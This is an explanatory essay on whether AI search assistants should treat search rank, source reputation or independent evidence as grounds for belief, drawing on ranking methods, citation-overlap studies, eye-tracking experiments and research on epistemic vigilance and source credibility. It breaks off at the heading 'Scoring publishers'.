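# Search rank as a sign of credibility: how language models weigh sources, and how they should

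## How search results reach an assistant, and where trust can enter

Many AI assistants search the web before they answer. A search system finds and ranks pages, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) receives the text of some of them, and the model writes a reply with links to a few. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model draws on documents that another program has fetched for it, as well as on what it learned in training. ChatGPT's web search and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its ordinary results, both work this way.

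Before the model reads the pages, another system chooses and sorts them. This upstream ranking can itself become a reason for belief. The assistant relies on borrowed trust when it repeats a claim because the page ranked first, and nobody has checked who published the page or whether the claim has support. It could instead weigh the source, by who is speaking and how they would know, or the claim, by the evidence that separate parties have found for it. Search engineers, psychologists, journalists and philosophers have each worked on part of the choice between these three approaches.

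### From the question to the answer

An assistant rarely searches with the exact words the user typed. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data stream behind more than 4,000 ChatGPT answers, including the searches the model ran. GPT-5.5 in its fast "Instant" setting sent one or two queries per answer, and none matched the user's wording exactly. GPT-5.4 in its slower "Thinking" setting sent almost twelve on average, over about three rounds, and more than half of the later queries named a particular website to search. When the question was in Chinese, GPT-5.5 searched only in English about 70% of the time. Before any ranking takes place, the model's choice of search terms has already limited which pages can turn up.

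A search engine then scores the pages in its index and returns a short list. For *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) archived every step of one such pipeline, in which GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions using a search service called Exa. Each search returned five results, with up to 10,000 characters of text from each page. The model could run up to three searches at once and then search again, and it collected a median of twelve different documents per question. The results had no rank numbers or scores, so only their order reflected the ranking. The answers cited a median of six documents, about half of what the model had received.

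Finally, the reader sees a single text instead of the ten links a search page would have offered. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how such a text affects people's views. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone with the same topic got the same twelve short results, of which four covered benefits, four covered harms and four were neutral. About four-fifths of the participants also got a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, which covered only the benefits or only the harms. Attitudes moved toward the summary's side by about 0.4 of a point on a six-point scale, although everything in the summary was also in the results. Summaries of harms also shifted what people intended to do and which policies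 they supported, but for summaries of benefits those two shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. Putting the summary at the top of the page strengthened only its effect on attitudes. Participants could not click on anything and the web addresses were fictitious, so the experiment resembles a quick look at a results page more than a determined search.

### What a ranker computes

Word matching, the oldest part of search ranking, scores a page higher when it contains the words of the query, and rare words count for more than common ones. Embedding similarity can find relevant pages that word matching misses. A neural network turns the query and the page into two long lists of numbers, and it is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. A search for "footbridge closed" can therefore find a page about a pedestrian crossing shut for repairs. Both methods measure how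 well a page matches the question, not whether the page is true, so two pages that give different dates for the same event can rank equally on relevance.

Links bring in the rest of the web. PageRank, the method on which Google's founders built their search engine, treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

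Here N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The result is the share of time a person would spend on page p if they followed links at random and occasionally jumped to a random page. The formula does not consider what a page claims. Google nevertheless describes links from prominent websites as generally a good sign that information is trustworthy, and it uses feedback from human quality raters to refine its systems. Modern engines combine link analysis with such quality criteria (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*).

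Engineers at the Chinese search company Baidu and their academic partners describe a more detailed scoring method in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026). A page's score is a function of four signals, whose weights change with the query. Relevance determines whether the page is a candidate. Authority depends on the type of website (government, company, verified individual), regardless of the question's subject. Freshness compares the publication date with how recent an answer the query needs. Quality means clear structure and readable presentation.

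Three of these signals go beyond relevance, but none of them tests a claim. A new article can repeat a policy that has lapsed, and a well-organised page can be wrong. Zhong and colleagues also give the example of a question about the actor Donnie Yen's height. One page matches the question almost perfectly, but its author only has a feeling that he is under 169 cm and gives no evidence. A conventional ranking therefore accounts for credibility, meaning how far a source or claim deserves belief, mainly through links and site categories. These reflect the website's standing and are weak evidence that the particular sentence an assistant repeats is true.

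### The lists that assistants see

Outsiders can rarely see the list of results that reaches a model, so most researchers compare the pages an assistant cites with the first page of Google. The overlap is usually small. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues asked four AI systems 1,000 consumer questions, such as "ten best smartphones", and compared the websites each one cited with those in Google's top ten. The average Jaccard overlap, which is the number of sites in both lists divided by the number in either, was 4.0% for GPT-4o and 15.2% for Perplexity, with Gemini and Claude in between. In a vendor's count over 15,000 prompts, reported in *User First Intelligence* (2026), an average of 12% of the pages that four assistants cited ranked in Google's top ten for the same prompt.

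Some of this gap comes from how overlap is counted. Two lists of ten sites that share five have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.33. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared exact pages and found an average overlap of 0.18 between AI Overviews and the ordinary Google results for the same query. With about nine pages in each list, that means two or three pages in common. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), which looked as far down as the top 100 links, reports more overlap when it matches websites instead, with GPT models furthest from conventional search and Gemini closest to it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, also matched websites. Across 7,583 Overviews, they found 29.8% of the cited sites missing from the first page of results, which means about 70% were on it.

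ChatGPT's sources overlap less with Google's results. Jiang and colleagues collected five pages of Google results for each of 80 questions and ran each question through ChatGPT twenty times. The Google results contained 6.4% of the pages that GPT-5.5 cited in any of those runs, and 22.8% of the websites. ChatGPT's sources also varied between runs, with 44.5% of the pages it retrieved for a question appearing in only one of the twenty. This chance variation must explain part of the difference from Google. It does not explain the differences between Google's own products, because Grossman and colleagues found much larger differences between those systems than between two runs of the same system.

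An assistant whose sources overlap little with Google's results still depends on upstream ranking, but by a different ranker using different search terms. The websites that do appear in both lists tend to be near the top of the conventional results. Zhang and colleagues compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. First place accounted for 23% of the positions that shared websites held in Bing and 15% in Google, compared with about 10% if all ten ranks had been equally common.

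It is less clear whether the AI lists are better or worse. Xu and colleagues gave websites a credibility score between 0 and 1, derived from expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Sites in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for sites on the first page of results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for 3,611 health questions. The Overviews cited only 44.4% of Google's top five results and favoured commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline over academic and government sources. The pages they cited scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, which cover matters such as named authors and references. Both findings can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Xu and colleagues rated whole websites and compared them with the entire first page, including social media. The health study rated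 individual pages and compared them with the top five results, and Google applies especially strict standards to health.

The order can change again between the search engine and the model. Zhong and colleagues describe a workflow in which the system keeps pages that contribute to an answer, assesses how trustworthy they are, removes irrelevant passages, merges duplicates and arranges the rest to fit a length limit. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) note in *Web search in Latin America* that AI systems can also re-order the lists they receive, for example to favour trusted domains. The first page in the model's input may therefore not be the top search result, and the model has no obvious way to tell whether it is.

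Local sources are among the pages most likely to be missing. Kerche and colleagues took 1,901 news events from nine Latin American countries and sent questions about them to three search engines and four language models. When a user searched from inside the country in the local language, only 41.3% of the news sources the search engines returned were domestic. For the language models, the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar, all well behind the current ones, so the size of the gap may have changed. But such models often rely on search engines, and a better model does not by itself fix the shortage of local news in search results.

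### Four ways a ranking can shape an answer

An invented example helps to show where trust comes in. Someone asks an assistant in which month a footbridge closed, and the search returns five results:

| Position | Page (all invented) | Month of closure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A content farm, meaning a site that mass-produces cheap articles to attract search traffic | March |
| 2 | A site that copied result 1 | March |
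| 3 | Another site that copied result 1 | March |
| 4 | The council's closure notice | May |
| 5 | A local newspaper that interviewed the engineer | May |

The first three results support March and the other two do not, but those three all go back to a single article, so March has fewer independent sources.

Suppose the assistant answers "March". One possible cause is exposure. If the search tool passes on only the top three results, the council's notice never reaches the model. The model could then answer "March" without trusting the ranking, and reading the remaining pages more carefully wouldn't help, because they give no other month.

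If all five results do reach the model, the cause may be a position effect, which is any change in the output that comes from where a document appears in the input. A model might make more use of text near the beginning of a long input because of how it processes such inputs. The content farm would then benefit from being first even if the order were random and nothing in the input indicated that a search engine was involved.

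Rank inference is judging a page more likely to be right because a search engine placed it first. Of the effects that position can have on a model's answer, only this one is borrowed trust in the strict sense. It can be hard to separate from the others, because reversing the list changes the answer in either case. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary both the order and what the model is told about it, for example by stating that the list is random.

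The last route doesn't require rank to influence the model. Rankers often put better pages higher, so a model that judged every page on its merits would still cite the top results most, just as a careful human reader might. In the footbridge case this route would help May, because the ranker has put the worst page first. Over thousands of ordinary searches, though, it can produce a strong correlation between rank and citation even if the model never trusts a page because of its rank.

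All four can look the same from outside. In the pipeline that Selvam and Ghosh recorded, the model cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared in first place and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth, a gap of 42 percentage points. When they swapped two documents that supported the same fact and changed nothing else, the higher place raised the citation rate by 7.9 points in one set of questions and had no effect in a second. The two comparisons cover different sets of documents, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share that page quality explains. Together, though, they show that a plain count of citations by rank can greatly overstate the effect of the order itself.

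## The case for treating rank as evidence

Selvam and Ghosh found that the order of search results affects what a model cites for some questions. This is a fault only if the order carries no information. A ranker compares far more pages than a reader can, and its scores draw on links and other signs of what people have found useful. Inferring credibility from rank could therefore be a sensible shortcut, depending on what the ranker measures and how much the reader already knows about the page.

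### The search engine as a surrogate expert

The central idea comes from the philosopher Thomas Simpson, whose 2012 article "Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool" describes the search engine as a "surrogate expert". Someone new to a subject might once have asked a librarian or a specialist where to look, and a search engine now does much of that work. Simon Knight summarises and responds to the article in a 2012 blog post of the same title for the Institute of Network Cultures. By Simpson's standards, a good engine returns relevant pages and misses few of them, puts a relevant one near the top, ranks credible sources ahead of others, and orders results in a way that someone could defend as a fair judgement of their relative relevance.

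The argument for deferring to such an engine resembles the argument for relying on any instrument. A driver can trust a fuel gauge without knowing how the sensor works, provided that the gauge has usually been right and shows no sign of a fault. A searcher can trust a ranking on the same terms without knowing the formula. The searcher also has an extra reason for trust, because links and quality ratings reflect the judgements of many other people, some of whom know the subject well. Judging a few pages by their text alone would discard that evidence.

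The comparison with a fuel gauge also shows where the argument is weak. A driver whose gauge is wrong finds out by running out of fuel. Searchers notice an irrelevant page within seconds, so years of searching do show them how well Google finds relevant pages. But someone who picks up a wrong date from a page may never learn that it was wrong, so ordinary use is much weaker evidence of how often the top result is true.

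Knight objects to the word "expert" on similar grounds. He argues that a search engine can indicate that someone is regarded as a good informant, but not that what the informant says is true, and he notes that Simpson accepts this. A first-place result is then a kind of referral, and referrals are evidence. A patient has good reason to listen to a specialist their doctor recommends, though how good depends on whether the doctor chose the specialist for skill or for being nearby. A search engine ranks pages largely by relevance. Of Simpson's standards, only the one about credible sources directly concerns whether a page deserves belief, and Knight adds that this standard is difficult for a computer to measure.

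A ranking may also reflect fewer independent judgements than it seems to. Bing Pan, who studied how students use Google, told UPI (2007) that their habits produce a "rich-get-richer" effect. Popular sites get more visits regardless of their relevance, the visits secure their high rank, and the rank brings more visits. A thousand clicks on the first result may therefore reflect its position more than a thousand separate opinions of the page. In a talk called *Google, Crowds and Mobs* (2011), Simpson argued that search engines that rely on past users' behaviour increasingly lead people to follow "foolish mobs" instead of a wise crowd. He thought search was still very useful for everyday questions but was becoming less useful for specialised ones.

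Simpson's main complaint in the 2012 article was about personalisation, where an engine adjusts results to the individual. If a ranking reflects what someone has clicked before, a page's high place partly reflects their own opinions, and they should not treat it as outside support. Simpson advised people to turn personalisation off, and saw a case for regulating search companies. Knight disagrees about some kinds of personalisation, since a search for restaurants ought to favour nearby ones, as a helpful local would. His harder case is two neighbours with identical habits, one of whom lives with a racist. If the housemate's searches affect the results, that neighbour may get slanted pages about a civil rights leader without having done anything to cause it. Knight wants engines to state the assumptions behind a personalised list. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell how much of a page's rank reflects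 other people's judgement.

A search engine can satisfy its users and still be a poor source of knowledge. *Answering machines*, a philosophical article on how to evaluate search engines, argues that they should be judged as sources of knowledge by standards that do not depend on what the user wants. This matters when deciding whether to defer to an engine's ranking, because clicks and repeat visits measure satisfaction.

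### What a model gains from a retriever's scores

A language model can make some use of another system's judgement of relevance. In *InsertRank*, Seetharaman, Dhole and Bansal (2025) asked four models to improve the order of a list of documents retrieved for a question. One version of the prompt included each document's BM25 score, a standard measure of word matching, and explained that the scores came from a retrieval system. Both versions listed the documents in order of score, so the scores mainly added information about the size of the gaps between documents.

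The researchers used two sets of questions that take some reasoning to match with the right document. BRIGHT has about 1,300 questions from a range of fields, and R2MED has 876 medical ones. They measured success from 0 to 1, with higher values when relevant documents appeared higher in the top ten. Adding the scores raised the average for every model on both sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained most, from 0.293 to 0.341 on BRIGHT, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gained only 0.003 on each set. Gains that small are hard to tell from noise, because the averages moved by up to 0.006 when Seetharaman and colleagues rescaled the BM25 scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a change that adds no information.

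They also shuffled the documents, again with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On BRIGHT, shuffling a list without scores lowered the result from 0.334 to 0.285, and adding scores to the shuffled list raised it to 0.322. Adding scores therefore improved the result by 0.037 when the order was random, but by only 0.011 when the list was already sorted by score. If order and scores carry much the same information, a model that has one should gain little from the other, which would explain this difference. The R2MED results do not fit that explanation, because shuffling slightly improved the result and adding scores to the shuffled list clearly lowered it, from 0.488 to 0.445.

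*InsertRank* supports deferring to search scores to assess relevance. Its tests measure only whether documents are relevant to the question, so they cannot show whether a model should believe a high-scoring page over a low-scoring one that contradicts it.

### How much a first place is worth

For truth, the value of a first place depends on how readily the ranker puts correct pages there compared with wrong ones. Take ten results for a factual question, eight of which give the correct answer and two a wrong one. Before looking at the order, the odds that any given page is correct are 8 to 2, or 4 to 1. Learning that a page came first changes the odds as follows:

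odds that the top page is correct = 4 × (chance that a given correct page comes first ÷ chance that a given wrong page comes first)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. First place counts in a page's favour if the ratio is above 1 and against it if the ratio is below 1.

| How the ranker behaves | Chance that each correct page is first | Chance that each wrong page is first | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the top page is correct |
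|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order is unrelated to truth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Each correct page is twice as likely to be first | 0.11 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Each wrong page is six times as likely to be first | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1/6 | 0.40 |

A ratio of 2 raises the odds from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 0.89. A ratio of 1/6 lowers the original 4:1 odds to 2:3, a probability of 0.40.

When order is unrelated to truth, the top page is still right four times out of five, because eight of the ten pages are right. An assistant that usually gives correct answers by repeating the first result has not shown that rank is informative, since it might have done as well with a page picked at random. The helpful ranker raises the top page's probability of being right by only nine percentage points. If only two of the ten pages were correct, the same ratio of 2 would raise that probability from 0.20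 to 0.33, and the top page would still probably be wrong.

The harmful ranker can arise without any ill will from the search company, if the people behind the wrong pages work harder at being found. In the footbridge example, the content farm earns its money from search traffic, while the council has little reason to care where its closure notice ranks. A ranker could have a ratio of 2 over all the questions people ask and 1/6 for the few on which someone profits from a false answer. An assistant cannot tell from a plain list of results which kind of question it is facing, so if it trusted rank according to the average ratio, it would be misled most on the questions where the top result is least reliable.

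### Counting the same evidence twice

The probabilities in the table apply to a reader who knows only a page's position. A reader who has opened the page knows much more, including some of the information the ranker used.

Suppose that a ranker favours official websites and that its ranking is otherwise unrelated to whether a page is correct. Suppose also that correct pages are three times as likely as wrong ones to be official. A reader who starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the top page is correct, then sees that it is on the council's official website, should move to 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. If the reader then doubles the odds because the page came first, they reach 24 to 1, or 0.96. This second step is a mistake. The page came first because it was official, and the reader has already counted that. Double counting lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of error from one in 13 to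 one in 25 without any new evidence.

To avoid this, the reader has to calculate the likelihood ratio among pages that look alike in text and source. For council notices, the ratio is the probability that a correct notice ranks first divided by the probability that a wrong one does. If the ranker uses only what the reader can also see, the ratio is 1 and rank adds no evidence.

Rankers use information that isn't in a page's text, such as how many websites link to the page and what earlier searchers clicked. A model that receives only the text lacks this information, so rank can still be useful evidence after the model has read the page. How useful it is depends on why the page ranked well. A page that repeats the question almost word for word may rank first for that reason alone, in which case its rank is little evidence of its standing. If a page matches the question poorly and still ranks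 first, there must be another reason, perhaps links from respected websites.

Rank is most useful before anyone has read the pages. A person facing ten links saves time by starting at the top, and loses little if the first page turns out to be useless. For the same reason, it makes sense for an assistant to use rank to decide which pages to fetch. Once it has the full text of five pages in its input, rank can no longer save that time, and should matter only for questions the texts and their sources don't settle.

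### What searchers do with rank

Experiments on human searchers bear on the same distinction between opening a page and believing it. The best known is *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), which tracked students' eyes as they used Google. Some students saw normal results pages, while others saw pages with the first two results swapped or the whole list reversed. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) had already given detailed figures from what appears to be the same experiment. The eye tracker produced usable data for 16 of the 22 Cornell undergraduates who took part. Six of them saw normal pages, five saw swapped ones and five saw reversed ones. Each student had ten tasks. Half were to find a particular website and half were to find a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The students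 typed their own queries, and none suspected that a program between their browser and Google was changing the order of the results.

Position strongly influenced which results the students clicked. The average rank of a clicked result was 2.66 on normal pages and 4.03 on reversed ones. If the students had kept choosing the same results wherever they appeared on a ten-item page, the average would have been about 8.3, so their choices shifted only about a quarter of that distance. They did sense that something was wrong, because they spent 10.9 seconds looking over reversed lists, compared with 6.5 seconds for normal ones, according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2007). Even with the extra scrutiny, Pan and colleagues report, students who saw reversed pages succeeded less often.

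To separate the effect of position from that of quality, the researchers asked five other people to judge how relevant the results looked from their short descriptions. On the swapped pages where the judges preferred the first result, students clicked only the first in 15 cases and only the second in one. Where the judges preferred the second result, students still clicked only the first in ten cases and only the second in seven. Relevance affected what students clicked, but it did not cancel the advantage of being first.

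Google's order deserved some of this trust. Across the normal and swapped pages, the judges preferred one of the top two results in 120 cases. In 72 of these (60%), they chose the one Google had originally put first, which is slightly better than chance. A comparison of first with tenth would probably favour Google more, since the first and second results are ranked next to each other. The students trusted Google's ability to rank results by what Pan and colleagues call their "true relevance to the query".

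About ten years later, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. They used the same three kinds of page but fixed the queries in advance. Students with normal pages gave Google's top result about 80% of their first clicks. The same result received about 55% when it was moved to second place and about 50% when it was moved to tenth. In a statistical model of all the clicks, relevance had much more influence than position (F values of 33.7 and 8.3, where a higher F means that a factor explains more of the variation). Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked (7.5 compared with 3.6).

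Schultheiß and colleagues conclude that people had become more independent of Google's order, but part of the difference from the original experiment may come from the method. Their students rated relevance themselves after finishing the task, when they often knew which result held the answer, whereas the original experiment used outside judges. Most of the students also studied library and information management or a related subject, which could make them unusually careful searchers. And a drop from 80% of clicks to 50% when a result moves down the page is still a large effect of position.

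People may favour the top results more strongly when a results page does not show which link has the answer. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search* (2007) found that people looking for a piece of information tried the top results even when these seemed less relevant, and suggests that they did so because they had confidence in the ranking. When people were looking for a particular website, the right result was easier to recognise from its description. This fits the argument about double counting, since a searcher with little other evidence has more reason to use rank.

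*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2023) tested whether people believe the top result more, which none of the experiments above did. Its three online experiments had 3,196 US participants in total and used mock results pages for questions about Covid-19. Each page listed ten results, with the accurate ones in random order, and some pages had a false result among the top three. Participants clicked the result they would choose to answer the question, then rated one to three of the results for trustworthiness on a five-point scale while the page showed each one's original rank.

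Position again affected clicks. Each step down the page reduced the odds of a click on an accurate result by about 16%. But position had no detectable effect on trust, whether or not people had clicked the result. The scale could pick up differences, since participants rated the results they had clicked 0.69 of a point higher than the others, and false results 1.56 points lower than accurate ones. The second experiment replaced familiar websites with obscure ones, which removed a clue people might have used instead of rank. The third also switched to questions on which medical sources disagreed. Rank made no difference to trust in either experiment.

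Williams-Ceci and colleagues argue that other researchers have widely misread the Cornell experiment by Pan and colleagues. Their example is a paper by Epstein and Robertson that cites the experiment as evidence that a high rank makes people trust a result more, as well as choose it more often. The experiment measured clicks and eye movements, and "trust" in the title of Pan and colleagues' paper means trust that Google puts the most relevant pages first. A person can trust Google to do that, open the first result and still doubt what it says.

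There is some evidence on the other side. *Misplaced trust* (Schultheiß and Lewandowski, 2021) describes a survey of students by Westerwick in which a high rank made the organisation behind a page seem more credible, and this in turn affected how credible its message seemed. According to *Maclean's*, Eszter Hargittai of Northwestern University worked on a study in which 102 students in Chicago carried out search tasks on camera. She told White (2010), in *Young people give Google, other top brand search results too much credibility*, that many students think, "Google placed it number one, so, of course it's credible."

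The 2023 experiments are stronger evidence on this point because they varied rank at random, measured trust directly and had far more participants. However, they used blatantly false claims, and their participants were younger, more liberal and more supportive of vaccination than Americans in general, so the findings may apply less to subtle errors or to the people most easily misled. The experiments do show that trusting a search engine doesn't necessarily mean placing extra trust in its top result. In the first experiment, 78% of those who saw Google's name on the page said they trusted Google, but they did not place more trust in the results it appeared to have ranked first.

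## The case for judging the source

A reader can judge a page by who published it instead of by its search rank. A council knows when it closed a bridge, while someone who rewrites other people's articles to sell advertising usually doesn't. On this view, an assistant should decide whom to believe by asking how each publisher would know the answer and whether that publisher has any reason to get it right.

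### Why listeners stay on guard

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) makes the psychological case for judging the source. Other people know things we don't, and in general they make mistakes no more often than we do, so relying on their competence is mostly safe. The bigger problem is that their interests may differ from ours. A speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener, and a false statement sometimes does that better than a true one. Listeners with no defence could lose more from lies than they gained from information, and would then do better to stop listening. Sperber and colleagues therefore argue that humans have a set of mental capacities, called epistemic vigilance, for managing the risk that others will misinform them.

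Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People pass close to strangers without fear, but they keep track of where others are heading and pay more attention when someone looks aggressive or distracted.

People direct some of this vigilance at the speaker. A reliable informant must be competent, with genuine information, and benevolent, intending to share it with this particular audience. A speaker can lack benevolence through malice or through indifference to whether a statement is true. Both qualities vary with the subject and the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

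Judging every speaker afresh on every subject takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, people rated the trustworthiness of strangers from photographs. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. The impressions were stable, but the experiment did not test whether they were right.

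Listeners also check what the speaker says against what they already believe. This takes little effort, because understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind anyway. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so you have to give up either your belief about Gil's job or some of your confidence in Lucy. You will probably change your mind about the job if you hardly know Gil and Lucy is his sister, but you will doubt Lucy if you have seen Gil treat patients.

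This check for coherence catches claims that conflict with what the listener already knows. It is almost useless against plausible falsehoods, as Grodniewicz notes in *Effective filtering*, a philosophical article that reviews experiments on language comprehension. Someone who has never heard of the footbridge has no reason to find March less plausible than May, so they may have little to judge the claim by except its publisher.

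Researchers in information retrieval divide credibility in a similar way. In *Credibility in Information Retrieval*, Ginsca, Popescu and Lupu (2015) associate expertise and trustworthiness mainly with the source, and quality and reliability mainly with the content. They give source and content equal standing because it is often impossible to tell where information on the web came from.

### Selective trust in children

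Children start to judge informants early. Sperber and colleagues report that 16-month-olds notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and that two-year-olds often try to correct statements they believe are false.

Clément, Koenig and Harris introduced children aged three to five to two puppets. The experimenters told the children that one puppet always gave the right answer and the other gave some strange answers, and the children could then see this for themselves. Four- and five-year-olds tended to prefer what the accurate puppet told them, but the result for three-year-olds was less clear. Based on several such studies, Sperber and colleagues think that children prefer competent informants from about the age of three.

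Children also respond to an informant's motives. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) found that three-year-olds preferred information from a kind puppet to information from a mean one. But when the experimenters described a puppet as a liar, three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway. Children did not work out that its claims were false until about age four. They therefore seem to prefer kind informants before they can reason about lies.

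### Does vigilance catch liars?

In *The evolution of testimony* (2013), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian accepts that people watch for deception but denies that they are good at detecting it. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory studies in which people typically watch videos of strangers and judge whether each is lying. They are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many people look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that tested this belief, five found that liars avert their gaze more than truth-tellers, six found the opposite and 35 found no relationship. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, also concludes that the evidence refutes the popular idea that liars give themselves away.

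Experience doesn't seem to help much. Grodniewicz reviews studies in which police officers did no better than other people, and others in which friends and romantic partners judged each other. Some of these found that friends and partners were less accurate than strangers, and even the better results were no higher than 65%.

Michaelian does not think the puppet experiments save the theory. The experimenters told the children which puppet to distrust or let them watch it make mistakes, and people rarely have such evidence in ordinary conversation. Michaelian explains the reliability of communication mainly by what deters people from lying. A liar has to suppress the truth, keep a story consistent and watch the listener for signs of doubt. Most people also feel bad about lying, and liars who are caught lose other people's trust. If people are mostly honest for these reasons, listeners can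 believe them by default and become suspicious only when something is plainly wrong.

Sperber's reply is summed up in its title, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013). As Grodniewicz explains, vigilance can work even if listeners don't catch each lie as it happens. Listeners discover many lies later, from physical evidence or from other people, and then trust the liar less. Speakers know this, so they lie less often. This benefits all listeners, even those who could never have spotted a lie themselves.

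Grodniewicz sides with Michaelian on how well people detect lies in the moment and with Sperber on the long-term effect, but admits that the evidence for the latter is weaker. Some of that evidence comes from an analysis by Abeler and colleagues of 429 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. In a typical experiment, people rolled a die, reported the number and received more money for a higher one. They gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The models that best fitted the results were ones in which people want both to be honest and to look honest. This supports Sperber's view that reputation matters, but it does not show how much everyday honesty depends on reputation.

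Sperber's mechanism depends on speakers having a reputation to lose. If a local newspaper prints a wrong date, its readers will complain, and it will still be publishing under the same name next month. The owner of a content farm can drop one web address and register another, and few readers will remember either. The fact that people are generally honest in conversation is therefore weak evidence that an unfamiliar website is honest.

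Michaelian's objection also has less force online. The 54% figure applies to judging strangers from a single performance, and the nearest equivalent on the web is judging a site by its layout and tone. But many publishers have a record that a reader can look up. A reader who does so is much like the children with the puppets, who had evidence about each informant before they chose.

### How much a name changes minds

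In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested what happens when people read the same text under different names. Students in a history course at Yale first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how trustworthy they found a long list of writers and publications. Five days later, a guest lecturer gave them booklets of four articles on current controversies, each ending with the name of its supposed author or publication.

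The researchers prepared a "yes" and a "no" version of the article on each topic, based on essentially the same facts. They attributed each version to a trusted source in some booklets and to a distrusted one in others. The students answered questions about the articles immediately after reading them and again four weeks later. The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings of an article.

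As the researchers had hoped, students trusted some sources far more than others. About 94% considered the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The table shows how often students moved towards an article's position immediately after reading it, minus how often they moved away.

| Question | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
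|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should antihistamines stay on sale without a prescription? | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* | 22.6% | A mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Is an atomic submarine practicable now? | J. Robert Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? | *Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board* | 22.9% | A right-wing columnist | −3.8% |
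| Will television reduce the number of cinemas? | *Fortune* | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

Most of the overall difference came from the submarine and steel articles. On cinemas, the gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*, though with about 30 readings for each source this could be chance. The students learned about as much from both kinds of source, answering 84.0% of factual questions correctly for the trusted ones and 81.5% for the distrusted ones, but they were clearly more likely to accept a trusted source's conclusion. They also tended to consider the distrusted author less fair, although the text was identical.

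Four weeks later, according to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook summary of the experiment, arguments from less credible sources were "equally likely to have changed people's minds" as those from trusted ones. Much of the gap closed because the trusted articles lost influence, and the rise for the distrusted ones was too small to rule out chance. Most of the students could still recall the source, so forgetting does not fully explain the change. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people gradually stop connecting what they read with where they read it. An assistant that blends several pages into one answer can break this connection immediately, unless it names the publisher next to the claim.

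Later experiments also found an effect of the source. An analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, combined many of them and found an average effect on attitudes immediately after reading of 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method. The size of the effect depended partly on how much people already knew about the subject. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* combines 18 experiments and finds that information about the source affects perceived credibility more than signs that other users approve do.

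None of this shows that people are right to give sources so much weight. Hovland and Weiss attached each name to both the "yes" and the "no" version, so a trusted name gave no indication of which conclusion was correct, yet it still influenced the students. Outside the laboratory, names are informative. A nuclear physicist is a better source on reactors than a party newspaper, and a student who cannot check the engineering has good reason to consider that. But the extra weight should depend on the source's expertise and track record, and people can be impressed by a name without knowing either.

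Sperber and colleagues make a similar point about reputations. In a small group, many people have first-hand experience of the person they discuss, but in a large population a good reputation often spreads among people who cannot check it and accept it because others do. A publisher's fame can then reinforce itself, as the rank of a popular page can.

### Scoring publishers

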